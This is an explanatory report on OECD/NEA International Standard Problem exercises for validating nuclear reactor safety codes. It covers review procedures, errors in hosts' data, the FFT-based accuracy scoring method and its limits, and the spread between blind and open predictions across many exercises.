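The participants review the final report first. The host then proposes outside experts, who should as far as possible have taken no part in the exercise. The secretary of the CSNI working group selects the reviewers, in agreement with its chairman, and names a review coordinator and a quality assurance reviewer. The host revises the report in response to their comments and then to those of the whole working group. Before the final draft goes to the Programme Review Group and the CSNI, it needs four signatures:

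- a member of the host organisation, as author;
- the review coordinator, for the science;
- the quality assurance reviewer;
- the chairman of the working group.

Only one of the four signatories represents the host. This is useful because a host has an interest in playing down faults in its own experiment. The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the host proposed the reviewers.

The host must also add an appendix on what it learned about organising an exercise, based partly on participants' comments, so that later hosts can avoid the same mistakes.

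Errors can survive review, as they did in the final report on ISP-50. The report dates the test to June 2009 in one place and July in another, and it dates one blind submission to December 2010, which must be a mistake for 2009. It also says the China Institute of Atomic Energy took part only in the blind round, although it records the institute's open calculation. These errors don't affect the technical conclusions, but readers need accurate dates to check whether an exercise was blind.

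If several organisations do substantial follow-up work, they can ask for the optional further workshop. It should follow the same rules as the main exercise, with an agreed set of quantities, a record of each code version and nodalisation, and plots against the measurements. Otherwise, participants could each choose the comparison that makes their revised model look best.

### When the specification or the data are wrong

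All these steps depend on the host's information being correct. In several exercises it was not, and some hosts noticed much sooner than others.

ISP-3 is the worst case. The experiment used a heated tube 4 metres long and 21 millimetres wide, with almost 10 metres of unheated pipe at each end. For comparison, the host offered only the pressure at both ends of the test section, the temperatures of the heater and the fluid, and the mass of fluid left in the system. NEA's catalogue lists the confusion over the initial conditions as only one possible reason why the results diverged, and by then nobody could separate it from the others. A first workshop and written answers to every question are meant to prevent this. NEA first published its procedures in 1977, the year after ISP-3.

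In ISP-5, simple arithmetic exposed the fault. The exercise simulated a large pipe break at the LOFT facility, with a dummy core in place of the nuclear one. The total measured outflow through the break came to about 1.39 times the mass of water that the system had held at the start. The hosts therefore multiplied all the flow measurements by a correction factor:

k = M / ∫ W dt = 1 / 1.39 ≈ 0.72

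Here M is the initial mass of water and W is the measured break flow, added up over the whole test. This correction makes the total plausible, but it is crude. It assumes that the outflow exactly equalled the starting mass, although the emergency systems injected more water and some may have stayed behind. It also applies the same factor throughout the test, although the flow instrument's error may well vary with the share of steam. One finding of ISP-5 was that some codes needed calibration to predict the break flow accurately. It is hard to have much confidence in a calibration against data that needed a 28% correction.

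KAERI handled the break flow measurement more carefully in ISP-50. For the first 364 seconds, it calculated the flow from the change in the amount of water in the cooling system. After that, it used load cells to weigh the water that had escaped. The "measured" break flow was therefore partly calculated, but KAERI kept track of the water throughout the test.

In ISP-40, the organisers gave participants an incorrect steam flow rate for the blind calculations of the first phase. In that phase, the European Commission's laboratory at Ispra sent tin oxide particles through a pipe 5 metres long and 63 millimetres wide, and some of them settled on the wall. In the second phase, the gas flow picked some of these particles up again. The error was serious because, as the exercise showed, the number of particles that stay in the pipe depends strongly on the flow conditions. The calculations tended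 to overestimate how much would settle, and the catalogue does not separate the effect of the wrong input from weaknesses in the codes. The organisers discovered the mistake before the second phase began, and participants later did open recalculations. Had there been only one phase, the error might have gone unnoticed until the final report.

Measurements in a reactor environment were so uncertain that the hosts of ISP-19 let participants choose among four sets of boundary conditions, three of which they recommended. Ten institutions took part, so even an equal split among the recommended sets would have left only three or four solving the same problem. One set consisted of local rod temperatures and heat transfer coefficients, and the exercise ended with a recommendation to avoid that type in future. A likely reason is that the host has to infer heat transfer coefficients from temperatures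 and can't measure them directly, so participants receive an interpretation of the data as if it were a known condition. ISP-41, on iodine, used a better method for a similar difficulty. Participants were asked for two calculations, one with inputs of their choice and one with a standard set of reaction rates.

Smaller faults are common among the exercises in NEA's catalogue. In ISP-9, the hosts found two leaks after the test and used supporting calculations to show that the effect was probably small. In ISP-16, sensors failed in the pipe that fed steam into the containment, which left the main input uncertain. Before ISP-22 started, the hosts had not specified the facility's heat losses well. The organisers of ISP-38 checked their important measurements extensively for consistency and found no significant problem. Every host should do this before releasing its data, because the whole exercise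 rests on them.

### A checklist for readers

The following questions can help a reader judge whether an exercise was properly run. The third is the most important, because without reliable measurements a comparison can't show which calculations are right. A "no" to questions 5, 6 or 7 does not invalidate an exercise, but good blind results are then weaker evidence of how the codes would perform on an unfamiliar plant.

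| Question | ISP-50 |
|---|---|
| 1. Did all participants get the same specification, and the answers to each other's questions? | Yes. The final report includes a summary of the questions and answers. |
| 2. Did the host report the actual test conditions as well as the planned ones? | Yes, a month after the test. |
| 3. Did the host check its measurements, for instance with a mass balance or a repeat test? | Yes, with both. |
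| 4. Did all blind calculations arrive before the results were available? | Probably, but six organisations missed the deadline. |
| 5. Were participants without data from similar earlier tests? | Not certain. KAERI had run almost the same test a year before. |
| 6. Did the host leave the calculations to others? | No. KAERI submitted one in each round. |
| 7. Did participants build their models independently? | Many could start from KAERI's model. |
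| 8. Does the report show which conditions each participant used? | Yes. |
| 9. Did the organisers preserve the blind calculations after the open ones came in? | Yes. The participants' reports on each round appear unaltered in separate volumes. |
| 10. Did anyone besides the host and participants have to approve the report? | Yes, the working group and the CSNI. |

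## Measuring how far a calculation is from the experiment

The host first plots the calculated and measured curves, with an error band for the instrument. If a calculation stays inside the band, the experiment can't show that it is wrong. In LOFT test L2-5, the large-break experiment behind ISP-13, the hottest cladding reached 1,078 ± 13 kelvin. Thirteen organisations later recalculated the test in BEMUSE, an NEA project on uncertainty methods. *Quantitative Code Assessment with Fast Fourier Transform Based Method* (Prošek and Mavko, 2009) reports that their peaks ranged from 973 to 1,250 kelvin, with both extremes far outside the band. A calculation can also get the peak right but have the rods heat up at the wrong time, so hosts have to judge the shape of each curve as well.

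### Grading by eye

The report on ISP-21, the PIPER-ONE test, divided the accident into three periods and graded the predictions of each phenomenon in tables. According to NEA's catalogue, participants did reasonably well on the rising level of the boiling mixture and the late recovery of pressure. They did worse on how fast the pressure fell, the flashing of water into steam in the core, and whether the rods dried out. Tables like these help code developers trace poor predictions to particular models.

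Graders also notice results that make no physical sense. The BEMUSE analysts marked curves as excellent, reasonable, minimal or unqualified. They gave the lowest mark to a Russian calculation in which the steam generator pressure oscillated unphysically, and to a Korean one in which the water entering the core cooled to about 320 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the emergency water. They also considered giving the lowest mark to a Spanish calculation in which the bottom of the hottest rod never dried out. The numerical scoring left out the temperature at the bottom of the rod, so only a person looking at the plots could have caught that error.

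The marks are still subjective, and graders can be inconsistent. For example, the BEMUSE report named KAERI's calculation, with a peak of 980 kelvin, as one of the two furthest from the measurement. Prošek and Mavko checked the curves and found that a Japanese calculation, with a peak of 973 kelvin, should have been named too.

### The Fourier method

The University of Pisa, which hosted ISP-21, devoted a second volume of its report to code accuracy, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*. In 1990, members of the Pisa group proposed the fast Fourier transform based method (FFTBM), which became the most widely used way to score system codes. *Accuracy Assessments with Fast Fourier Transform Based Method (FFTBM)* (Coscarelli, Raimato and colleagues, 2011) lists what the group wanted from an error measure. It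 should be simple, have no units, need little engineering judgement and not depend on how long the accident lasts. It should also account for earlier errors and for errors that offset each other.

A Fourier transform splits a record into a constant part and a series of waves, and gives the amplitude (the strength) of each. The "fast" version is just an efficient way to compute it. The analyst puts the measured and calculated curves on the same time scale, subtracts one from the other to get an error signal, and transforms both the error signal and the measured curve. The average amplitude, AA, is then:

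AA = (sum of the error amplitudes) / (sum of the measured amplitudes)

A perfect calculation scores 0, and a score of 1 means an error of about 100%.

Real applications use at least 512 points per curve, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an instrument reads 10, 8, 6, 4 and a code calculates 10, 7, 5, 4. The error signal is 0, −1, −1, 0.

- **Constant part.** Add up the values. The measured amplitude is 28 and the error amplitude is 2.
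- **One wave over the record.** Subtract the third value from the first, and the fourth from the second, then combine the two differences as the sides of a right-angled triangle. The measured differences are 4 and 4, so the amplitude is √32, or 5.66. For the error they are 1 and −1, which gives √2, or 1.41.
- **Two waves over the record.** Add the values with alternating signs. The measured amplitude is 10 − 8 + 6 − 4 = 4, and the error amplitude is 0.

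AA is therefore (2 + 1.41 + 0) / (28 + 5.66 + 4), or about 0.09.

The method also produces a weighted frequency, WF, which shows whether the error is slow or rapid:

WF = (sum of each error amplitude × its frequency) / (sum of the error amplitudes)

Three different calculations of the same four readings show how the two measures behave:

| Calculated values | Error | AA | WF (waves per record) |
|---|---|---|---|
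| 10, 7, 5, 4 | Too low in the middle | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 10, 9, 5, 4 | Too high, then too low | 0.09 | 1.59 |
| 10, 10, 8, 6 | Right shape, one reading late | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The errors in the second row average zero, but they do not cancel in AA. WF distinguishes this calculation from the one in the first row. Coscarelli and colleagues generally prefer a low AA with a high WF, because slow errors tend to matter more in these accidents. Prošek and Mavko report that in practice analysts calculated WF but based no judgement on it. This weakens the case for the Fourier transform, since summing the absolute errors would also prevent cancellation.

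### Weights and acceptance limits

Analysts normally score 20 to 25 variables and combine them into a total:

AA(total) = sum of (weight × AA) over all variables

The weights add up to 1. Each is proportional to the product of three factors. One reflects how accurately instruments can measure the variable, another its relevance to safety. The third, normalisation, allows for physical links with the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, the primary pressure. Prošek and Mavko give the customary values, from which the products follow:

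| Variable | Measurement accuracy | Safety relevance | Normalisation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Cladding temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Primary pressure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Steam generator pressure | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Mass of coolant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Water level | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Core power | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
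| Pressure drop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Flow rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

A fluid temperature carries almost eight times the weight of a flow rate, and more weight than the temperature of the cladding that the emergency systems protect. The host's choice of variables also affects the result, because each added temperature measurement increases temperature's share of the total.

A calculation is usually considered acceptable if its total is below 0.4 and its value for the primary pressure is below 0.1. Totals up to 0.3 are rated "very good", up to 0.5 "good", up to 0.7 "poor", and above 0.7 "very poor". A calculation with a total between 0.4 and 0.5 is therefore rated "good" even though it exceeds the limit for acceptance.

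The limit of 0.4 came from experience with earlier calculations. *Review of Application of FFTBM Method for Code Accuracy Quantification* (Cai, D'Auria and Shan, 2022) explains that 0.3 was too hard to reach because it required very good knowledge of the boundary conditions and a very detailed nodalisation. The limit therefore reflects what good analysts could achieve and does not show how large an error a safety case can tolerate.

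Defenders of the method can argue that its judgements are public and the same for everyone. Prošek and Mavko insist that the weights stay fixed for all comparisons of the same class of accident, so nobody can choose them to favour a particular code. This argument is stronger for using the method to compare calculations of one test than for setting a universal pass mark. According to Cai and colleagues, analysts who applied the method to molten fuel falling into water in ISP-39 found it useful only for ranking the calculations. The number of variables also affects the total. In ISP-42, ten variables were too few to describe the test, yet some later applications used two or five.

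### What a good total can hide

Suppose a host scores only three variables, and a calculation gets 0.05 for primary pressure, 0.2 for cladding temperature and 0.9 for break flow. With the customary weights, the total is:

(1.00 × 0.05 + 1.08 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.9) / (1.00 + 1.08 + 0.20) ≈ 0.20

This counts as very good, although the break flow is almost entirely wrong. With equal weights the total would be 0.38.

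The method's developers intended analysts to check first that the calculation reproduces every important phenomenon, and to calculate a total only if it does. Hosts do not always apply this rule strictly. In ISP-50, KAERI scored 22 variables over the first 2,000 seconds. All 16 open calculations had totals between 0.20 and 0.38, which met the overall limit, although only three had predicted which loop seals would clear.

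Researchers at Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, where Prošek and Mavko work, added a count of discrepancies to the method. They multiply each variable's AA by its weight and by the number of variables, then count the results above 0.4. This is an improvement, but it can still miss a large discrepancy in a variable with a low weight. In the example above, the break flow's AA of 0.9 becomes 0.24 after the multiplication, so the count is zero. Publishing the AA of every variable would be a simpler remedy.

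No score of this kind can detect two wrong assumptions that together give the right curve. In the CASP-2 containment exercise, some participants matched the peak pressure partly by assuming an unrealistically thin coat of paint, which would have improved their AA scores.

### The same calculation with a different score

A calculation can score much worse if it predicts an event well but slightly too early or too late. Prošek and Leskovar give two examples in *Extensions of the fast Fourier transform based method for quantitative assessment*. In one BEMUSE calculation, the rods heated up about a second too early. Moving the curve by a second reduced its AA from 0.324 to 0.214. In ISP-46, a test on the melting of real reactor fuel, one of the best calculations of hydrogen production scored 1.095, or "very poor". Shifting it by 281 seconds reduced the score to 0.442.

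To detect such cases, Prošek and Leskovar calculate a second score, AA(M), which uses only the strength of the waves and ignores their timing. Their time-shift indicator is:

I = (AA − AA(M)) / AA(M)

A value above 1 suggests a possible shift, and a value above 2 makes a shift fairly certain. Engineers must then judge whether the shift is acceptable. The peak temperature and the duration of the heat-up usually matter more for safety than the exact starting time. But many safety systems start at a set pressure, so a shift can indicate an error in the pressure calculation.

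The choice of time window can matter even more. For a steam-line break on the PKL facility, Coscarelli and colleagues list a University of Pisa calculation whose AA for reactor vessel pressure was 0.025 over the first 1,030 seconds and 0.266 over the whole 4,410 seconds. The score for a whole record is also not an average of its parts' scores. The two halves of the four-point example score 0.10 and 0.17, but the whole scores 0.09.

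The choice of unit affects AA because the constant part of the measured curve is in the denominator. If 10, 8, 6 and 4 were degrees Celsius, converting both curves to kelvin would reduce AA from 0.09 to 0.003 without changing the error. Everyone therefore has to use the same unit, and the normalisation factor of 2.4 for fluid temperatures can't be right for both scales.

The user also has to choose the sampling frequency and a cut-off frequency above which the method excludes waves, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *FFT-BM, Code Accuracy Evaluations with the 1D Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) Methodology* (2004) explains for the program the agency distributes. In BEMUSE, leaving out half the frequencies reduced the AA of one French calculation of the break flow from 0.407 to 0.302. A host should fix all these settings before it sees any calculations.

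### Removing an artificial jump

A Fourier transform treats a record as one cycle of a pattern that repeats forever. When a pipe breaks, the pressure starts high and ends low, so the repeated pattern jumps where one cycle ends and the next begins. This jump adds waves that have no physical meaning. In the measured curve, they enlarge the denominator of AA and make the calculation look more accurate than it is. They can also distort how AA changes with the length of the time window. In *Use of Fast Fourier Transform for Sensitivity Analysis*, Prošek and Leskovar show a cladding temperature for which AA rose and then partly fell as they lengthened the window, although the calculation was still wrong.

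The remedy is to attach a mirror image of the record so that the combined curve ends where it began. For the pressure in LOFT L2-5, Prošek and Mavko found that mirroring reduced the sum of the measured amplitudes from 25.9 to 16.3, which would raise AA by 59% if the error amplitudes stayed the same. Across the BEMUSE calculations, the average total rose from 0.27 to 0.37.

They nevertheless kept the limit of 0.4 for the time being. This is hard to justify, because the limit came from experience with unmirrored scores. A calculation that used to pass comfortably can now fail without any change in its predictions. Totals are comparable only if the analysts treated the jump in the same way.

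### When the measurement is wrong

AA is calculated as if the measured curve were exact. If the instrument in the four-point example were accurate only to within 1 unit, the calculated values 10, 7, 5, 4 would all lie within its error band, and there would be no evidence of any error in the calculation. A constant instrument error of 1 unit would by itself produce an AA of 0.11, which is above the limit for primary pressure.

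The weights address some of this objection, since flow rates count for less partly because they are hard to measure. But a weight applies to a whole class of variables and can't show whether a particular discrepancy is larger than the uncertainty of a particular gauge. Smoothing helps with noise. In an IAEA exercise on heavy-water reactors, the best pressure calculation narrowly failed with an AA of 0.117, then passed with 0.079 after Prošek and Leskovar smoothed the measured curve.

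Smoothing does not correct a systematic error. The LOFT documentation listed the break as opening at 0 seconds, but the data suggest 0.3 seconds. The participants were apparently unaware of the discrepancy. Over the first 100 seconds, four of the 14 break-flow calculations had a time-shift indicator of 2 or more. The score was useful here because it revealed a fault in the reference data. The safest practice is to publish the error bands alongside the scores.

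### Criteria for a particular purpose

ISP-41 used limits with a direct physical meaning. Participants calculated how much iodine escaped from water into the gas above it, in a steel vessel with a radioactive source, as the hosts changed the water's acidity in steps. To pass, a calculation had to predict the iodine concentration in the gas to within a factor of ten and the concentration in the water to within 20%. A limit as wide as a factor of ten is reasonable for a quantity that can change by orders of magnitude. A safety analyst can also use it to judge how far wrong an estimate of airborne iodine might be, which is not possible with a total AA of 0.4.

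Only three of the nine calculations met both criteria. When participants repeated the calculations with an agreed set of rate constants, four of nine met both. NEA's catalogue nevertheless concludes that "all the codes" could reproduce the results reasonably well under the restricted test conditions.

The conclusion makes some sense if it is about what the codes can do with suitable inputs. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's follow-up report, their performance relies extremely heavily on the rate constants users choose. Even so, the pass counts do not show that every code was capable. The catalogue names four codes as examples, so the three passes in the first round can't have covered them all. The four passes in the second round could have covered them all only if each came from a different code.

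The agreed constants may have helped so little because they covered how iodine sticks to surfaces and moves between water and gas, but not the chemistry that radiation causes in the water, which was the most important process according to the catalogue. A regulator who receives a single calculation learns more from the five failures out of nine than from the statement that the codes are capable.

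The experiment was also deliberately simple. In *International Standard Problem ISP-41 FU/1 Follow-up Exercise (Phase 1)*, Ball, Glowa and colleagues describe its conditions as narrow, with a single temperature, no organic impurities and controlled steps in acidity. In the follow-up, participants varied these conditions in their calculations and compared the codes with one another. AECL, the Canadian company that had co-hosted ISP-41, reported that the codes agreed reasonably well on the direction of most effects. Testing their accuracy under more realistic conditions was left to a later step with more complex experiments.

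## How widely the predictions differed

In exercises from the 1970s to ISP-50, participants usually calculated the pressure in the cooling system and the order of events reasonably well. They were much less accurate on how fast fluid left through the break, where the remaining water collected and how hot the fuel became. In containment tests, the overall pressure was similarly easier to calculate than the local concentrations of gas or particles. Exact figures for the spread are scarce, because NEA's catalogue mostly describes it in phrases like "considerable scatter".

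### A large break with a nuclear core

ISP-13, one of the better-documented cases, was based on an experiment at the LOFT reactor on 16 June 1982. The operators ran the reactor at 36 megawatts, opened two valves to simulate the complete rupture of a main coolant pipe, and switched off the main coolant pumps a second later. They delayed the emergency pumps by 24 and 37 seconds to allow for the time diesel generators would need to start. Cladding temperature peaked at 1,077 kelvin after 28.5 seconds.

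*International Standard Problem 13 (LOFT Experiment L2-5) Preliminary Comparison Report* (Burtt and Crowton, 1983) compared the measurements with 12 calculations that 11 organisations made using five codes. Eight of the calculations counted as blind because the organisations had submitted their models before the test.

| Event | Measured | Blind calculations | Open calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
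| Emergency tanks start to inject | 16.8 s | 12.8 to 19.3 s | 15 to 17.8 s |
| Pressuriser empties | 15.4 s | 5 to 17 s | 8 to 28 s |
| Cladding reaches its peak temperature | 28.5 s | 10 to 50 s | 5.2 to 50 s |

The tanks inject when the pressure has fallen far enough, so the first row mainly reflects how well participants calculated the pressure. The spread in the second row depends partly on the definition of "empty". In the Los Alamos calculation, the pressuriser (the vessel that controls the system's pressure) was 95% empty after 16.5 seconds and 99% empty after 28 seconds.

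The times in the last row make the disagreement look larger than it was. The measured cladding temperature rose quickly and then stayed high and nearly flat, as did several of the calculated temperatures, so a difference of a few degrees can shift the time of the maximum by 20 seconds. The German calculation also stopped at 28.8 seconds, so it could not have shown a later peak. Only five blind calculations gave a time. The closest, from Britain's Central Electricity Research Laboratories, gave 24 seconds, but its peak of 1,155 kelvin was 78 kelvin too high.

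The errors in the break flow were more serious. Every blind calculation except the Swiss one overestimated the total loss of water, and the Swedish one was about 50% too high after 30 seconds. In the cold leg of the intact loop, where emergency water meets steam, the instruments recorded slugs of water passing through. The predictions for this pipe ranged from full of water to full of steam.

Some errors came from particular models. In the Swedish calculation, for instance, the coolant pumps reached nearly four times their initial speed, while the real pumps never ran faster than they did at the start.

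### Why the fuel temperature is harder than the pressure

Pressure depends largely on how much mass and energy remain in the whole system, so a local error often has little effect on it. The temperature of a fuel rod depends on whether water is touching that part of the rod. For a rod that gives off heat steadily, the relation is:

T(cladding) − T(fluid) = q / h

The cladding is hotter than the fluid by q/h, where q is the heat leaving each square metre of cladding per second and h is the heat transfer coefficient. If q is 50,000 watts per square metre and boiling water covers the rod, with an h of 10,000 watts per square metre per degree, the difference is only 5 degrees. If the water level drops and steam cools the rod with an h of 100, the difference is 500 degrees. An analyst who then underestimates h by 20% gets 625 degrees. Real rods take time to heat up, but a small error in the predicted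 water level can still lead a code to treat a section of the rod as cooled by steam when water covers it, or the reverse.

ISP-27 was based on a small-break test at the BETHSY facility in Grenoble, a 1/100-scale model of a 900-megawatt French reactor with 428 electrically heated rods. The hosts simulated a two-inch break without high-pressure injection and delayed the operators' emergency procedure, so the core became uncovered. The 25 participating institutions submitted 28 blind calculations using nine codes. According to NEA's catalogue, the calculations got all the important trends right, and some predicted the overall behaviour well. But participants had trouble predicting the break flow even though they knew the characteristics of the nozzle, and they generally underestimated heat transfer in the core as the water boiled away, an error that by itself makes the predicted rod temperatures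 too high.

In ISP-22, 17 institutions from 14 countries made blind predictions that differed considerably from the measurements. The exercise as a whole involved eight codes. In the test, the Italian SPES facility, a 1/427-scale model of a three-loop plant, lost all feedwater to its steam generators. The generators could no longer remove the heat, the relief valve opened and the core dried out. The operators then started the emergency feedwater. Participants generally failed to predict the flow in the reactor's cooling system after this water arrived. At that stage, steam was condensing in the steam generators and the water was running back towards the core, so the flow depended on heat transfer in the generators, which was a weak point of the calculations.

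The older code RELAP4 had a more basic problem in ISP-22. It assumed that steam and water were at the same temperature, which made it unsuitable for simulating the injection of cold water. ISP-1 had exposed the same weakness in the codes of 1973.

### Hydrogen that does not mix

Overheated fuel cladding can react with steam to produce hydrogen, which can escape into the containment and burn. The average hydrogen concentration can be much lower than the concentration in one part of the building. If the average is 5% but all the hydrogen is in the upper third, that third contains 15%.

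ISP-29 tested whether codes could predict layering in a containment atmosphere. The test took place in the German HDR containment, which was 50 metres high and had a volume of 11,000 cubic metres and about 70 compartments. It simulated a long small-break accident, with a mixture of helium and hydrogen released after 740 minutes. Ten institutions from eight countries took part with five codes, and half of the users used CONTAIN. Their predictions of local hydrogen and steam concentrations varied considerably and tended to underestimate how strong the layering was.

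A likely reason is that most containment codes were lumped-parameter codes, which treat each room, or part of a room, as one well-mixed volume. A layer inside such a volume cannot appear in the results. The analyst can divide the room into more volumes, but has to guess in advance where the layers will form.

The results of ISP-35, nearly two years later, look better. The Japanese organisation NUPEC released helium and sprayed water into a 1,300-cubic-metre steel vessel with 25 compartments. Twelve institutions from ten countries used eight codes for the blind calculations. NEA's catalogue records qualitative agreement on the main parameters of mixing, with some discrepancies. The spray stirred the atmosphere efficiently, and lumped-parameter codes already assume a well-mixed atmosphere, so the better results should not be credited to progress in the codes.

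ISP-47 also included computational fluid dynamics (CFD) codes, which divide a room into many small cells and so can calculate layers and jets directly. The exercise used the French facilities TOSQAN and MISTRA and the German facility ThAI, in order of increasing difficulty. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Standard Problem* (2007), it was the first exercise of its kind to provide detailed fields of gas velocity and concentration. Such measurements matter because a code can predict the pressure correctly even when its predicted gas distribution is wrong.

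In TOSQAN, where participants knew the results, the calculations were generally accurate for periods when steam condensed at a steady rate. *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-47 on containment thermal-hydraulics* reports that they did not reproduce the transitions between those periods well, and that some missed major phenomena altogether. This limitation is significant because an accident consists largely of transitions. CFD's finer cells alone did not solve the problem. Kelm, Müller and Allelein (2018) write in *A Review of the CFD Modeling Progress Triggered by ISP-47 on Containment* that CFD codes needed better models of turbulence in buoyant flows, of condensation, and of how layers form and dissolve.

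### Aerosols wrong by a factor of a hundred

The widest clearly quantified spread was in ISP-37, where calculated aerosol concentrations scattered by up to two orders of magnitude, and most were too high, even though the participants knew the measured results. The hosts put hygroscopic aerosol, whose particles absorb moisture, into the Frankfurt model containment and measured how quickly it disappeared from the air. Twenty-two institutions from 12 countries modeled the experiment with CONTAIN, MELCOR, FIPLOC, GOTHIC and other codes. The hosts shared the results because they considered the experiment too complex for a blind exercise.

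A factor of a hundred need not mean that the physics was wrong by a factor of a hundred. If particles settle at a constant rate λ, the concentration C falls exponentially:

C(t) = C(0) · e^(−λt)

If the real concentration has fallen to 1/10,000 of its starting value, a calculation with half the correct settling rate gives 1/100, which is a hundred times too high. Underestimating the particle diameter by 30% is enough to cut the rate by about half, because the settling speed of a small particle is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter.

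Humidity had a large effect because moist particles grow and fall faster. The NEA's catalogue attributes most of the scatter to the codes' limited ability to predict humidity, condensation and air flow. The humidity readings also had large uncertainties, and unknown leakage from the building made the pressures hard to compare.

The overestimates are less worrying to a safety analyst than underestimates would have been, because they exaggerate how much radioactive material could escape. But this holds only if the codes would also overestimate for a real plant, and the NEA advises caution in applying the results to one.

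The codes poorly predicted ISP-39, in which molten oxide fell into water in a process lasting only seconds. Thirteen institutions from ten countries used eight codes or code versions, again with the experimental results available. They generally underestimated the energy release and pressure, and their calculated positions of the steam and melt fragments after 0.9 seconds differed greatly. The hosts were unsure how fast the melt had entered the water, but sensitivity calculations suggested that this speed had little influence on the predictions. The catalogue describes the scatter as "not yet acceptable" for an open exercise.

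### What participants gained from seeing the results

Several exercises had both blind and open calculations. Some reports count institutions and others count calculations:

| Exercise | Blind | Open | Difference in the open calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-13 | 8 | 4 | Similar strengths and weaknesses |
| ISP-22 | 17 | 4 | Explained some of the earlier failures |
| ISP-25 | 7 | 3 | Better, mostly through the treatment of nitrogen |
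| ISP-27 | 28 | 20 | Generally better |
| ISP-33 | 21 | 20 | Generally better, partly because participants knew about the leaking valve |
| ISP-35 | 12 | 3 | Resolved some uncertainty about the vessel's pre-heating |
| ISP-50 | 17 | 16 | Total error about 12% lower on average, for 12 pairs |

Most of these are poor before-and-after comparisons because the blind and open groups differed. In ISP-35, only three institutions did open calculations, and two of their four codes had not been used in the blind phase. Analysts who return for a second round may also be the most capable or have the most time. ISP-50 is more informative because it allows a comparison of paired calculations.

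In ISP-13, the Swiss reactor institute EIR used the same code for a blind and an open calculation. For the open one, it divided the core into two channels with several volumes each, instead of a single volume, and raised its break-flow multiplier from 0.8 to 0.848. The emergency tanks then started after 15 to 16 seconds instead of 13.8, closer to the measured 16.8. But the blind calculation had been the only one to show the cladding 0.99 metres up the core cooling abruptly twice, as it did in the test, and the open calculation did not show this. The blind result was probably luck, because at that height EIR had calculated an average rod, which is cooler than the hottest rods and easier to rewet, and had not got the initial rise in temperature right.

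Open calculations can improve because analysts correct their inputs, use better physics or tune the model to the answer. The clearest attempt to separate these causes used the HDR hydrogen tests. In *Detailed Assessment of the Heiss Dampf Reaktor Hydrogen-Mixing Experiments E11*, Wolf, Holzbauer and Cron (1999) recalculated two of the tests with five codes after correcting several faulty inputs that the HDR project had supplied.

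In test E11.4, hydrogen entered low in the building, into a well-mixed atmosphere. With the corrected inputs, ordinary lumped-parameter codes agreed excellently with most of the important measurements. In test E11.2, the basis for ISP-29, the atmosphere was layered. The corrections substantially improved on the blind predictions there too, but the results still contained errors in the layering and the hydrogen distribution. When Wolf and his co-authors varied other inputs, predictions of some quantities improved and others got worse. They predicted hydrogen concentrations better by changing certain inputs beyond what was then normal practice.

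Part of the blind error in E11.2 did not come from the codes. The errors that remained after the correction are good evidence of a weakness in the modelling, and the trade-off between quantities is typical of tuning. The unusual inputs improved the results, but they may have done so by compensating for missing physics. Only a blind test of the same method on another experiment could show whether they did.

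A faulty input from the host can also skew all participants' results in the same direction. In ISP-28, a French test on melting fuel, the hosts specified how well the insulation around the rods conducted heat. Their formula underestimated the heat loss, so calculations that used it predicted rod temperatures that were too high. Agreement among the 15 institutions would not have ruled out this error.

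ISP-25, on the British ACHILLES facility, provides the best evidence that better physics improved the predictions. In a large-break accident, compressed nitrogen drives water out of emergency tanks. When the water runs out, the nitrogen follows and pushes a surge of water up through the core. The blind predictions for a bundle of 69 heated rods varied widely, partly because the codes had trouble with a gas that does not condense. NEA's catalogue attributes most of the improvement in the open phase to better modelling of such gases. However, some participants had improved their modelling by trying different code options, and assumptions about flow resistance were also decisive. Because participants in the open phase knew the measured results, it is hard to tell whether they chose options that were physically correct or only matched the data.

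Break flow is the quantity most open to tuning. In ISP-27, one team changed its break model after comparing it with the conditions measured at the inlet. *Break modeling for RELAP5 analyses of ISP-27 Bethsy* describes the resulting improvement as significant. Using measured inlet conditions is more defensible than adjusting a multiplier until the curves match, because it tests the break model separately from the rest of the calculation. However, this test gives little indication of how accurate a blind prediction would be, since the code must then calculate the inlet conditions.

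Predictions usually improved in the open phases, but the gain was modest in the one exercise with a good set of paired blind and open scores. In the exercises where this was checked, corrected inputs accounted for a substantial part of the gain. The rest came from a mix of better physics modelling and tuning, which most reports do not separate.

### Whether accuracy improved over the decades

The spread of the predictions can't be meaningfully compared across years, because the exercises became harder and their rules changed. Early participants calculated water leaving a pipe, while later ones calculated melting fuel, aerosol chemistry and the flow of gas between rooms. ISP-16 and ISP-23 both concerned pipe ruptures in the HDR containment, but ISP-16 was open and ISP-23 was blind. The results of ISP-16, in 1985, were "satisfactory", whereas those of ISP-23, in 1989, scattered considerably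 in the early phase.

The range of predictions also depends on the number of participants. If errors follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is about 2.3 standard deviations for 5 calculations and about 3.9 for 25. ISP-21 had 5 institutions and ISP-27 had 25, so the range in ISP-27 would be almost 70% wider even if everyone were equally accurate. Hosts could avoid this effect by reporting the standard deviation or the middle half of the results.

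The codes changed too. Karwat, in *The Contribution of International Standard Problem Activities to Containment Code Validation*, counts more than 25 codes in eight containment exercises over ten years. Few of them appeared often enough to show a trend.

Near-repeats of the same experiment are more useful. The German CORA facility heated small fuel bundles until they broke down, for ISP-31 in 1993 and ISP-36 in 1996. Both exercises were blind, and all five codes used in the first were used again in the second. In both, participants predicted the initial heating quite well but not when the reaction of steam with hot metal would make the temperature run away. They also could not model how control-rod material attacks the cladding. Predictions of the final blockage of the core were fairly good in 1993, but only some were right in 1996. The weaker 1996 predictions are not evidence that the codes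 had got worse, because ISP-36 used a Russian-type bundle and several codes did not properly treat the oxidation of its steel and boron carbide. Together, the two exercises suggest that the codes made little visible progress on the main difficulties in three years.

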